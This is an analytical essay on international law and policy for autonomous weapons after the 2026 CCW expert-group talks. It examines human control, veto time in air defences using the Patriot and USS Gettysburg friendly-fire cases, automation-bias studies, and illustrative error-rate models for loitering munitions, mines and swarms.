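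States also disagreed about what the list obliges them to do. The ICRC called the measures a minimum that every autonomous weapon requires, though the details vary. Israel regarded them as practical tools to use where appropriate. The United States held that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm are always necessary, but that deactivating a weapon or intervening in its operation is sometimes not feasible.

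Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control at every phase, according to the United Nations transcript. He added that the measure on mission parameters allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised earlier.

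Few states would dispute what he said about constant control, although Sri Lanka had argued for continuous oversight. It is less clear whether the text sets a new standard. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair had earlier moved the requirement from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to these weapons, which suggests that the requirement adds something to existing law. But the ICRC agrees with Türkiye that control over a weapon's effects is not a new rule, though it believes existing law already demands a great deal. Two governments could therefore agree that the text sets no new standard and still disagree about whether a particular attack was lawful.

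### Whether the notion is too vague to be law

These differences will matter more if the elements become binding. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's parties gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition "meaningful human control" risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that merely moved the argument to what "meaningful" means.

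Proportionality, like human control, is a vague standard. No treaty sets the number of civilian deaths that would be "excessive" for the destruction of a bridge, yet the rule has been treaty law since 1977 and armies train their officers to apply it. Courts have also made it somewhat more specific. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Ukraine's delegate referred to this standard in the GGE and said that leaving control undefined could be a deliberate strategy, provided that states understood what they were choosing.

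The reply shows that law can contain vague standards, but not that "control" is vague in the same way. Proportionality requires the attacker to compare civilian harm with military advantage, so lawyers who disagree about forty deaths at a bridge are answering the same question. Lawyers who disagree about control may not even agree on what must be controlled. The ICRC means control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack, while Sri Lanka wanted real-time control over the weapon's operation. Roff and Moyes themselves listed "Meaningful human control over what?" among the points that states still had to negotiate.

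A rule on control must also guide engineers. Years before a commander can weigh harm against advantage in a particular case, engineers have to decide whether to install a link for recalling the weapon. Roff and Moyes observed in 2016 that designers had not agreed on what form of control to build in.

Proportionality is judged case by case, and it is not an entirely encouraging model for human control, since courts have seldom convicted anyone for a disproportionate attack alone. Sri Lanka feared that militaries would use the same kind of reasoning, invoking "operational context" to lower the threshold for control.

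More definite measures can remedy much of this. Under the same convention's amended mines protocol, for example, no more than one in ten remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Engineers can design to that figure and inspectors can test it. The 2026 measures contain no such figures, and the ICRC acknowledged that they set no precise limit on area or time. They do at least include providing a way to deactivate the weapon and preventing it from substantially changing its own mission without a human's authorisation. If the measures are obligatory, "control" can remain a broad standard with some firm duties under it, much as proportionality applies alongside more specific rules on mines. If they are only examples, as Israel reads them, a state could use none of them and still say that it had exercised control indirectly.

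## Whether a human veto works in fast defensive weapons

Most proposed treaties on autonomous weapons would leave missile defences in service. Governments usually justify these weapons partly by saying that a person supervises them and can stop them. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences in 2017, and the oldest model still in use dated from 1957. Armed forces have therefore had decades of experience supervising such weapons, and some of the accidents are well documented.

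### How the weapons choose what to shoot at

Phalanx is an American radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence. Its software checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path would hit the ship and whether its speed is within the range at which the gun will fire. The crew can adjust this range. None of these checks identifies the object, so an aircraft that approached the ship at the right speed could pass all three.

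Many larger systems also use "identification, friend or foe" (IFF), which sends a coded radio query to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. A correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or a friend with a broken transponder. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, guns like Phalanx rarely have IFF.

Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, protects a wide area. Its software classifies an object by characteristics such as its flight profile and whether it answers the IFF query. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on an expert meeting, records a speaker's estimate that Iron Dome stopped almost 90 per cent of its targets. The same speaker said Iron Dome had sometimes mistaken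 friendly aircraft for threats.

Air defences generally have both an approval mode and a veto mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that guns like Phalanx normally operate in veto mode because they are the last line of defence, while Patriot and Iron Dome crews choose a mode to suit the threat. They warn that there is too little public information for a detailed comparison.

The supervisor usually sees a symbol on a screen, with a position, speed and heading, that already reflects the software's classification. The supervisor can typically switch the weapon off, hold its fire or break off one engagement. Some control comes earlier, as with C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx, which protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its computer uses the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to work out zones in which the gun may fire, and a commander decides when to activate the system.

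### Eight seconds for a decision

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. It will arrive in 22 seconds. If the system needs 8 seconds to track the missile and 6 seconds to intercept it, a person has 8 seconds to veto the launch. These figures are illustrative, but the time allowed for tracking is reasonable. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Rapier, a British air-defence system, takes 6 seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile.

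In 8 seconds, a trained sailor could probably read the symbol, compare it with the list of expected flights and press a button, but he would hardly have time to radio the aircraft carrier and wait for an answer.

Now suppose four objects appear at once and he needs 4 seconds to examine each. If the weapon requires his approval, he can approve two launches, and the other two objects get through. If he has only a veto, the ship fires at all four, but he has examined only two. If one of the four is a friendly aircraft and he picks which two to examine at random, there is an even chance that he never looks at it.

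Even if the missiles appear 3 seconds apart, so that each has its own 8-second window, the sailor falls another second behind with every missile. He finishes the fifth decision just in time and the sixth a second late. Requiring approval would therefore weaken the ship's defence most in a mass attack, when the ship most needs automatic fire. A veto preserves the defence, but people check a smaller share of the objects as their number grows.

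The time a person has to decide depends heavily on how far away the radar first detects the missile. Detecting it at 30 kilometres instead of 15 would leave 30 seconds rather than 8. A radar aircraft that can detect missiles over the horizon may therefore improve human control more than a better stop button would. Incoming crewed aircraft usually leave more time because they are slower than missiles. At 250 metres a second, a jet takes a minute to cover 15 kilometres.

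### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire on 22 March 2003, when it shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, as the jet began its descent. Engineers had based the classification criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made them broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.

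The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

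The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was operating without its normal links to headquarters. People launched the missile, so the Tornado case is evidence against relying on human approval, not just on a veto. The crew had more than seven times as long as the sailor in the example, but they mainly needed information they did not have.

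In April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Adding people to the decision gives little protection if they all make the same mistake, which may well happen if their screens draw on similar data. In another incident, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery.

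A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later called the Patriot operating protocol "largely automatic", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. The task force said heavy missile attacks would require such a design. It also found that identification friend or foe (IFF) performed very poorly and that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft.

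In 2003, Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew thousands of missions. This matters because the share of alarms that are false depends on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are in the air. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistakes one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. With 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles, it will raise about 10 false alarms and 10 true ones, so an operator who trusts every alarm will be wrong half the time. With 1,000 friendly flights and 500 missiles, the same operator would almost always be right. Training operators to trust alarms because that works in a mass attack can therefore be dangerous in a war with many friendly aircraft and few missiles.

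The Pentagon cleared the operators who shot down the Tornado, according to Aviation Week's *Pentagon Clears Patriot Crews in Friendly-fire Shoot-downs*. That seems fair, since the British inquiry also found that they had followed their rules. Disciplining or replacing them would therefore not have fixed the problem.

### What experiments show about trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability warrants. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

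Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. This suggests that a little familiarity with AI can make people trust it more than no familiarity would.

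However, the experiment mainly measured how often people switched, and switching is sensible when the advice is right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The study is therefore weak evidence about trained operators.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied people closer to those who would operate these weapons. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

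Those percentages appear to include trials in which the algorithm was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, a statistical model estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets started out better at the task, but the difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference, though their study design cannot show this. The cadets were also volunteers, and the surveys took place three years apart.

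The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high. If the advice was correct about half the time, people would have rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes many people who kept their first answer because it already agreed with the algorithm.

Neither experiment tested a veto. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the software's classification from the start. Participants also could not make a supervisor's typical mistake, which is to do nothing while the weapon attacks the wrong target. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure such errors of omission. They also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy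 varies. A good missile defence is accurate nearly all the time, so the cadets' 8.3 per cent may understate the risk in a real control room. But a real operator has much more practice and far more to lose, which may reduce that risk.

### The Red Sea in 2024

Leaving the decision to fire entirely to people might avoid the problem of supervisors trusting machines too readily, but people also misidentify targets. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's captain had decided to fire, believing that the ship faced anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that had attacked earlier that night. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile struck, and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

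The Navy's investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's system showed the two jets as "unknown". The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

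U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's public summary, attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge a bad decision strongly enough. It does not mention the faulty equipment, but TWZ reports that the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the cruiser's combat system. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The error was therefore not purely human, even though people had full authority.

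The case shows that human authority is of little use without reliable information. An automatic mode would not necessarily have done better, because it would have used the same radar and the same faulty IFF, and it might have fired at a third jet that the ship targeted but did not attack. Time alone would not have been enough. After the first report of an engagement, the responsible watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, although an airman had radioed "Stop shooting at us."

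In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Boulanin and Verbruggen recount that the ship's Aegis system correctly indicated that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress, believed a fighter was descending to attack them. Training operators to distrust their system could therefore lead to deaths. Operators need to know when the system is reliable, which requires working checks such as identification friend or foe (IFF) and a clear warning when those checks fail.

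In a more recent case, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s on 1 March 2026, and all the airmen survived. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers blamed a Patriot battery, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The incident is relevant to supervising automatic defences only if a Patriot was responsible.

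### The case for a defensive exception

The usual argument for allowing these weapons rests on five premises, and American policy exempts some defensive weapons from senior review on similar grounds. The premises fit a missile approaching a warship well, but not every target the same systems can attack.

| Premise | Missile approaching a warship | Crewed aircraft | Rocket intercepted over a city |
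|---|---|---|---|
| The target is an object without people in it | True | False | True |
| Few civilians are in danger | Usually true at sea | Uncertain, since airliners may be nearby | False |
| The weapon defends a fixed site or its own ship | True | True, but its missiles may strike far away | True, but debris falls elsewhere |
| There is no time for approval | Often true | Often false | Often true |
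| A supervisor can stop mistakes | Partly true | Doubtful, on the record since 1988 | Partly true, but not once the interceptor has hit |

A participant at the ICRC meeting argued that missile defences are "anti-materiel" weapons and therefore not lethal. That description fits C-RAM, which engages only incoming projectiles, but the ship version of Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats, which usually carry crews. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this difference mainly to the higher risk on land of hitting civilians or the wrong target. A speaker at the meeting said that C-RAM had operated for 11 years without a reported incident of collateral damage. That record is encouraging, but it depends on what people reported, and crews ran the weapon only for limited periods.

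Intercepting a rocket over a city can endanger civilians with falling debris, but it may still be justified. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in ...", so a defensive purpose does not itself exempt a weapon from the rules on attacks. Whether interception reduces the danger to civilians depends on where the rocket would land. If it is about to hit an apartment block, falling fragments are probably the lesser danger. If it is heading for an empty field, intercepting it over a suburb may endanger people whom it would have missed. Iron Dome's landing forecast can distinguish these cases faster than a person could, and commanders can decide beforehand which districts to protect. C-RAM's shells destroy themselves if they miss, which reduces the danger from the shells but not from the rocket's wreckage.

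Crewed aircraft are a more serious problem for the exception. The people aboard may be friendly, civilian or trying to surrender. Aircraft also leave more time for human judgement, as the minute before the Tornado shootdown shows. An obvious rule would allow automatic fire only at missiles, rockets and shells, and require approval for anything that might have a crew. The US Navy already reserves the fully automatic mode of Aegis for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen.

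That rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had classified it as a missile. The crews who fired at the F/A-18s in 2003 and 2024 also believed they were shooting at missiles. A defensive exception therefore needs conditions on how the system classifies targets and when it may fire by itself. The classification criteria should match the enemy's actual weapons, and crews should leave automatic mode when IFF or the data link fails, unless an attack is clearly under way and friendly aircraft are elsewhere. A crew can meet these conditions before the last 8 seconds begin.

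They would still reduce protection somewhat. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, friendly jets were returning to the carrier only hours after Houthi missiles and drones had come through the same airspace. A commander who switches off automatic fire to protect the jets accepts a greater risk to the thousands of sailors on the carrier.

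## Limits on time, area and number of attacks

Ship and base defences fire at incoming objects, usually for seconds at a time, whereas a loitering munition searches for its target, sometimes for hours, over ground its user may not be able to see. The longer and farther it searches, the more things it may encounter that nobody considered at launch. According to Digital Watch, the GGE therefore recommended in 2023 that states limit the types of target these weapons can attack and the duration and scope of their operations.

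The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contains the rule behind such limits. It prohibits using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use. The rule became paragraph 32 in the 2026 text.

### From unpredictability to indiscriminate attack

An attacker has to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects and limit them. The rule prohibits an attack if the commander foresees that the weapon will hit every vehicle on a road but cannot prevent it. It also prohibits sending out a weapon with a single small warhead without any idea whether it will hit a tank or a school bus. Because the rule refers to the circumstances of use, it may allow a weapon over open sea but prohibit the same weapon in a town.

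The ICRC regards paragraph 32 as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The argument that connects them has four premises:

1. Attackers may use a weapon only if they can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires.
2. They cannot do this unless they can foresee, within some range, what the weapon will strike and what harm will follow.
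3. With an autonomous weapon, they can foresee this only if they know roughly what the weapon will meet and how it will respond.
4. In some uses, attackers do not know enough about one or the other.

The attack is therefore indiscriminate in those uses. The first premise restates Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, and the third follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon.

The second premise is easier to dispute because Article 51(4) does not mention anticipation. But the article requires attackers to limit effects "as required by" the Protocol, which also forbids directing attacks at civilians and causing them excessive harm. Attackers therefore need some foresight. A government could argue that a munition with a five-kilogramme warhead and a two-hour battery has limited effects whatever it hits, but a small explosion on the wrong bus is not limited in the sense the Protocol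 requires.

A commander need not know which enemy radar an autonomous munition will hit, provided that every reasonably likely strike would be lawful. Similarly, a gunner cannot say where a particular shell will land, but she knows from firing tables how widely the shells will scatter and can keep the whole pattern away from a village. The commander's attack becomes indiscriminate if the likely strikes include many on civilians, or if she has no idea what the likely strikes are.

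The fourth premise is a factual claim about particular weapons in particular places. Anyone who uses the argument to show that autonomous weapons as a class are indiscriminate therefore needs evidence that the premise holds in every case.

### What the 2026 text lost

According to a summary on the website of the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the GGE's final report does little more than reiterate existing IHL. On the last evening, Türkiye's delegate said that paragraph 32 and others containing the word "must" reflect only existing obligations and bind each state only to the extent of its own, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. The ICRC considers the ban on indiscriminate attacks binding on every state as custom, but Türkiye declined to acknowledge that the paragraphs express settled customary law. It could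 therefore accept the general ban and still dispute how much a commander must anticipate.

Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft contained a companion rule requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in IHL and that states interpreted them differently. Another United Nations transcript shows that the chair told the group on 3 September that he had added explanations of what the terms meant in this context. The adopted text nevertheless contains none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

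Losing the explicit requirements for predictability and reliability may matter less than it seems, because paragraph 32 still requires both indirectly. A commander cannot anticipate a weapon's effects without knowing how often it makes mistakes. Paragraph 32 does not require explainability in the same way, since engineers may know from thousands of trials how often a piece of software is wrong about tanks even if they cannot explain why it recognises them. Traceability mainly helps investigators after an attack, a stage that paragraph 32 does not cover.

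Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version dropped references to design and development. This change may matter more, because engineers determine much of a weapon's predictability long before a commander receives it. The commander can refuse to use the weapon or use it somewhere safer, but cannot make it more predictable.

### Software, surroundings and learning

A commander may be uncertain how the software will behave, what the weapon will encounter, or how the software will change after launch.

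Engineers can reduce uncertainty about the software by testing it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a munition mistakes no more than 2 per cent of civilian lorries for army lorries, they would need to try it on about 150 randomly chosen civilian lorries without a mistake. To show with the same confidence that it mistakes no more than one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. The test lorries must also resemble those in the war. A trial with clean lorries in summer is weak evidence about muddy lorries in snow, and weaker still about lorries that an enemy has disguised.

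Mexico asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript from 2 September. The ICRC likewise wanted to keep a requirement to test weapons in "realistic and variable" environments. Such tests would help, but engineers can only test for conditions that someone has anticipated.

Testing reduces uncertainty about the weapon much more than uncertainty about its surroundings. Good software might recognise a convoy of refugees, but the commander cannot know at launch whether one will enter the area. Recent reconnaissance would help her, and so would a smaller area. Reconnaissance also goes out of date faster in some places than in others. A photograph of an empty salt flat may stay accurate for a day, but one of a crossroads for only a few minutes.

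Test results become less reliable if a weapon's software keeps learning after deployment. Most machine-learning software stops training before anyone uses it, so engineers test the same version that is deployed. If the software learns during a mission, it is no longer the version they tested. This is why the ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if learning changes how it applies force.

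The December 2025 draft includes a measure against systems that change their own mission parameters, and it expressly covers changes "through real-time machine learning". This would stop a munition from enlarging its own search area. A munition could also keep its instruction to attack army lorries but change which images its software classifies as army lorries. That could be just as dangerous and harder to notice, but it is less clear whether the measure would stop it.

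Combat also provides poor training data. Software learns from corrected mistakes, but a unit that destroys a lorry far behind enemy lines seldom finds out for certain whose lorry it was. An enemy who knew that the software was learning could mislead it by driving decoys past the sensor.

Still, a ban on all adaptation would go too far. A heat sensor that adjusts to the afternoon sun is probably less likely to mistake warm rocks for engines. It seems better to freeze the software that recognises and selects targets during a mission, and to let other functions adapt within limits that engineers have tested. A unit could retrain the target recognition software between missions, but it would then need to test the new version. The December draft called for a review of any modification with a significant impact on these functions.

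In September the chair replaced "substantially", which he found ambiguous, with "material" to describe the changes that need a human's authorisation. "Material" may not be much clearer, because whether a rise in the error rate from 2 to 3 per cent is material depends on where the weapon is searching.

### A model of a searching weapon

The figures in this model are invented for illustration. A munition with one warhead flies over an area looking for army lorries. The area it searches is

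*A* = sensor width × speed × time

If the sensor covers a strip 1 kilometre wide and the munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 2 hours, *A* is 1 × 100 × 2 = 200 square kilometres. That is half of the 20-kilometre square in the earlier example of a commander hunting radars. The number of mistakes to expect is

expected wrong matches = *A* × density of civilian look-alikes × error rate

A look-alike is a civilian vehicle of roughly the right size and shape. The error rate is the share of look-alikes that the software mistakes for army lorries, here 2 per cent. In a desert with 0.01 look-alikes per square kilometre, a search of 200 square kilometres would produce 200 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.04 expected wrong matches, an average of one every 25 missions. In a town with 50 look-alikes per square kilometre, the same search would produce 200 × 50 × 0.02 = 200 expected wrong matches per mission.

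The munition has one warhead, so it cannot destroy 200 vehicles. In the town, only the number of warheads limits the number of wrong attacks. A drone with six small bombs could make six, and a gun with a full magazine could make many more.

The chance that the munition attacks a civilian also depends on how many army lorries are in the area. Suppose the 200 square kilometres contain ten, and the software recognises 90% of those the munition passes over.

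| Place | Civilian look-alikes per km² | Expected wrong matches in 2 hours | Average time to a wrong match | Chance that the first match is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.01 | 0.04 | 50 hours | 0.4% |
| Farmland | 1 | 4 | 30 minutes | 31% |
| Town | 50 | 200 | 36 seconds | 96% |

The munition and its software are the same in every row. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the software classifies 98 per cent of civilian lorries correctly, yet a commander who used the munition in the town would almost certainly hit a civilian vehicle. Reliability therefore depends on both the weapon and where it is used, so it makes little sense for a legal review to approve such a weapon without specifying the conditions of use.

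If better software cut the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.02 per cent, the expected number of wrong matches in the town would fall from 200 to 2. But the chance that the first match was wrong would still be about 18 per cent, because civilian vehicles would outnumber army lorries by a thousand to one.

A time limit reduces the risk to civilians less when there are plenty of real targets. On the farmland, cutting the search from two hours to 12 minutes lowers the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle from 31 to 22 per cent. The shorter search gives the munition fewer chances to find a civilian lorry, but also fewer chances to find an army lorry first. If the army lorries have already left, the same cut lowers the chance from 98 to 33 per cent. A time limit is therefore most useful when the commander's information about the enemy is wrong or out of date.

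No practical time limit would be enough in the town, because the munition would have to stop searching after about a second and a half to bring the expected number of wrong matches down to 0.04, as in the desert. The commander would need a different weapon, a person to approve the strike, or a much smaller area where she knew what was there.

The model spreads vehicles evenly, although they gather on roads, at markets and in convoys. It also ignores that the error rate changes with smoke, snow and decoys, and that errors are not independent of each other. If the software always mistakes one make of milk lorry for an army lorry, an average error rate of 2 per cent understates the risk in a district with thirty of those milk lorries. The model counts a full bus and an empty tractor as one mistake each. It leaves out people standing next to a real army lorry and soldiers trying to surrender,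 so an attack with no wrong matches could still be unlawful. IHL also does not set an acceptable number of wrong matches.

The commander may also have little idea of the density, since people flee in wartime, which makes peacetime maps unreliable. But the densities of the desert and the town differ by a factor of 5,000, so she could use even a very rough estimate to judge which one her search area resembles.

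### Loitering munitions that hunt radars

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that can stay in the air for hours and dives on the source of a radar signal. A radar seeker can pick up signals from many kilometres away, so the Harpy might search a strip 20 kilometres wide instead of 1. In two hours at 100 kilometres an hour, it would cover 4,000 square kilometres. But few civilian objects emit a signal like that of an air-defence radar. If there were one look-alike per 10,000 square kilometres and the error rate were 2 per cent, the expected number of wrong matches would be 0.008.

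The greater danger is that the munition correctly finds an enemy radar beside a block of flats. For such weapons, a rule on area should mainly keep the search away from populated places, and the size of the area matters less. The rule on time should depend on how quickly the radars can move, because a large fixed radar will still be in place tomorrow, while a crew can drive a mobile one into a village and switch it on within the two hours.

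The same manufacturer's later Harop has a camera and a radio link, so an operator can look at the target and abort the dive. People can therefore supervise this kind of weapon, at least while the link works. A government that buys a version without a link would need to explain why limits on time and area are enough.

### Anti-vehicle mines

A mine stays in place, so the number of wrong matches depends on how many civilian vehicles pass and what share of them set it off. Many anti-vehicle mines explode under the weight of any heavy vehicle, so that share is close to 100 per cent for buses, tractors and loaded lorries. If 20 such vehicles use a road each day, the first will arrive after a little over an hour on average, so a 30-day limit on the mine's life will not protect it.

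The road must be closed with fences, signs and guards to protect these drivers. The weapon also needs a limited lifespan, because people may return years later, after the army has left and the signs have fallen down.

Some newer mines use a vehicle's sound and vibration to tell tanks from cars, and Russia's PTKM-1R can attack a vehicle from above at a distance of tens of metres. Better sensors lower the error rate, but they also let one mine attack vehicles across a wider area, even those that never drive over it. A fence that was far enough from an old mine may therefore be too close to a new one.

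### Swarms

A swarm is a group of weapons that share information and coordinate their movements, sometimes with one person overseeing all of them. Suppose that 100 munitions search the same 200 square kilometres of desert, which contains two civilian look-alikes, and that each munition has a 2 per cent chance of attacking each look-alike. If the munitions make mistakes independently, the chance that at least one attacks a given look-alike is 87 per cent, and the expected number of civilian vehicles hit rises from 0.04 for a single munition to about 1.7. If they all make the same mistakes because they run the same software, the expected number stays at 0.04, although many of them may attack the same vehicle. A real swarm would probably fall somewhere in between, since its members share software but see a vehicle from different angles.

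Engineers could design two munitions so that neither attacks unless both identify the same target. This would reduce an error rate of 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent if their errors were independent, but would not reduce it at all if their errors were identical. An army that wants to rely on this method therefore needs to measure how often the errors coincide.

The number of munitions one person can oversee also depends on the place. Suppose an operator must approve every attack and needs 15 seconds to examine each match, so he can examine 240 an hour. In the desert, each munition finds four or five matches an hour, nearly all of them correct, and he could keep up with about fifty munitions. In the town, each finds more than a hundred an hour, and he could not keep up with three. A rule allowing twenty munitions per operator would therefore be needlessly strict in the desert, while in the town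 it would leave him with far more matches than he could examine.

A limit on the number of attacks must apply to the swarm as a whole. If it applied to each munition, a swarm of 100 single-warhead munitions could make 100 attacks without exceeding a limit of one. The phrase "functionally integrated combination" in the 2025 definition gives some support for treating a coordinated swarm as a single weapon.

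There is a reasonable argument for exempting missile defences from limits on the number of engagements, because a ship's gun limited to five would stop defending the ship when the sixth missile arrived. But the chair's decision drops the limit for all weapons, including those that search for vehicles or people among civilians. For those weapons, the number of attacks may be the only limit that still works after everything else has gone wrong.

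### Figures in earlier treaties

States have set numerical limits in weapons treaties before. A 1907 Hague convention requires unanchored contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. The closest precedent is Amended Protocol II of 1996, the mines protocol to the CCW. It allows no more than one in ten remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, typically because a battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an aircraft scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days and up to 10 after 120 days.

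Neither mechanism has to be nearly perfect. If they fail independently, a self-destruct mechanism that fails one time in ten and a back-up that fails one time in a hundred together meet the standard of one failure in 1,000. Engineers could use the same approach for a loitering munition, with a timer that ends the mission and a battery that would run out soon after the timer was due to end it.

The protocol sets no figures for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines and requires a similar mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". Many governments wanted stricter rules for these mines, but the CCW's parties could not agree on them at their 2006 review conference.

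China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have all joined the protocol, so several of the governments most wary of binding rules on autonomous weapons have accepted numerical rules on mines under the same convention. The protocol made this easier by letting states postpone compliance with the self-destruction figures for up to nine years, which China and Pakistan did.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 uses figures to decide which weapons escape a ban. Some artillery shells release sensor-fuzed submunitions, which scan the ground for a vehicle as they descend and fire at it. They select targets much as a loitering munition does, but over a small area and within seconds. The convention does not treat a munition as a cluster munition if it meets all of these conditions:

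- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilogrammes;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Germany's SMArt 155 shell and the Swedish-French BONUS shell, with two submunitions each, qualify. The American CBU-105 bomb, with 40 small warheads, does not.

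The convention sets no limit on the area that a submunition may search, but in practice the area is small. The makers of BONUS put it at up to 32,000 square metres (0.032 square kilometres). In the model's town, one submunition with an error rate of 2 per cent would make 0.032 × 50 × 0.02 = 0.032 wrong matches on average, fewer than the loitering munition makes in the desert. Gun crews normally fire such shells at vehicles that somebody has just seen, so real targets are more common in that area than in the town as a whole.

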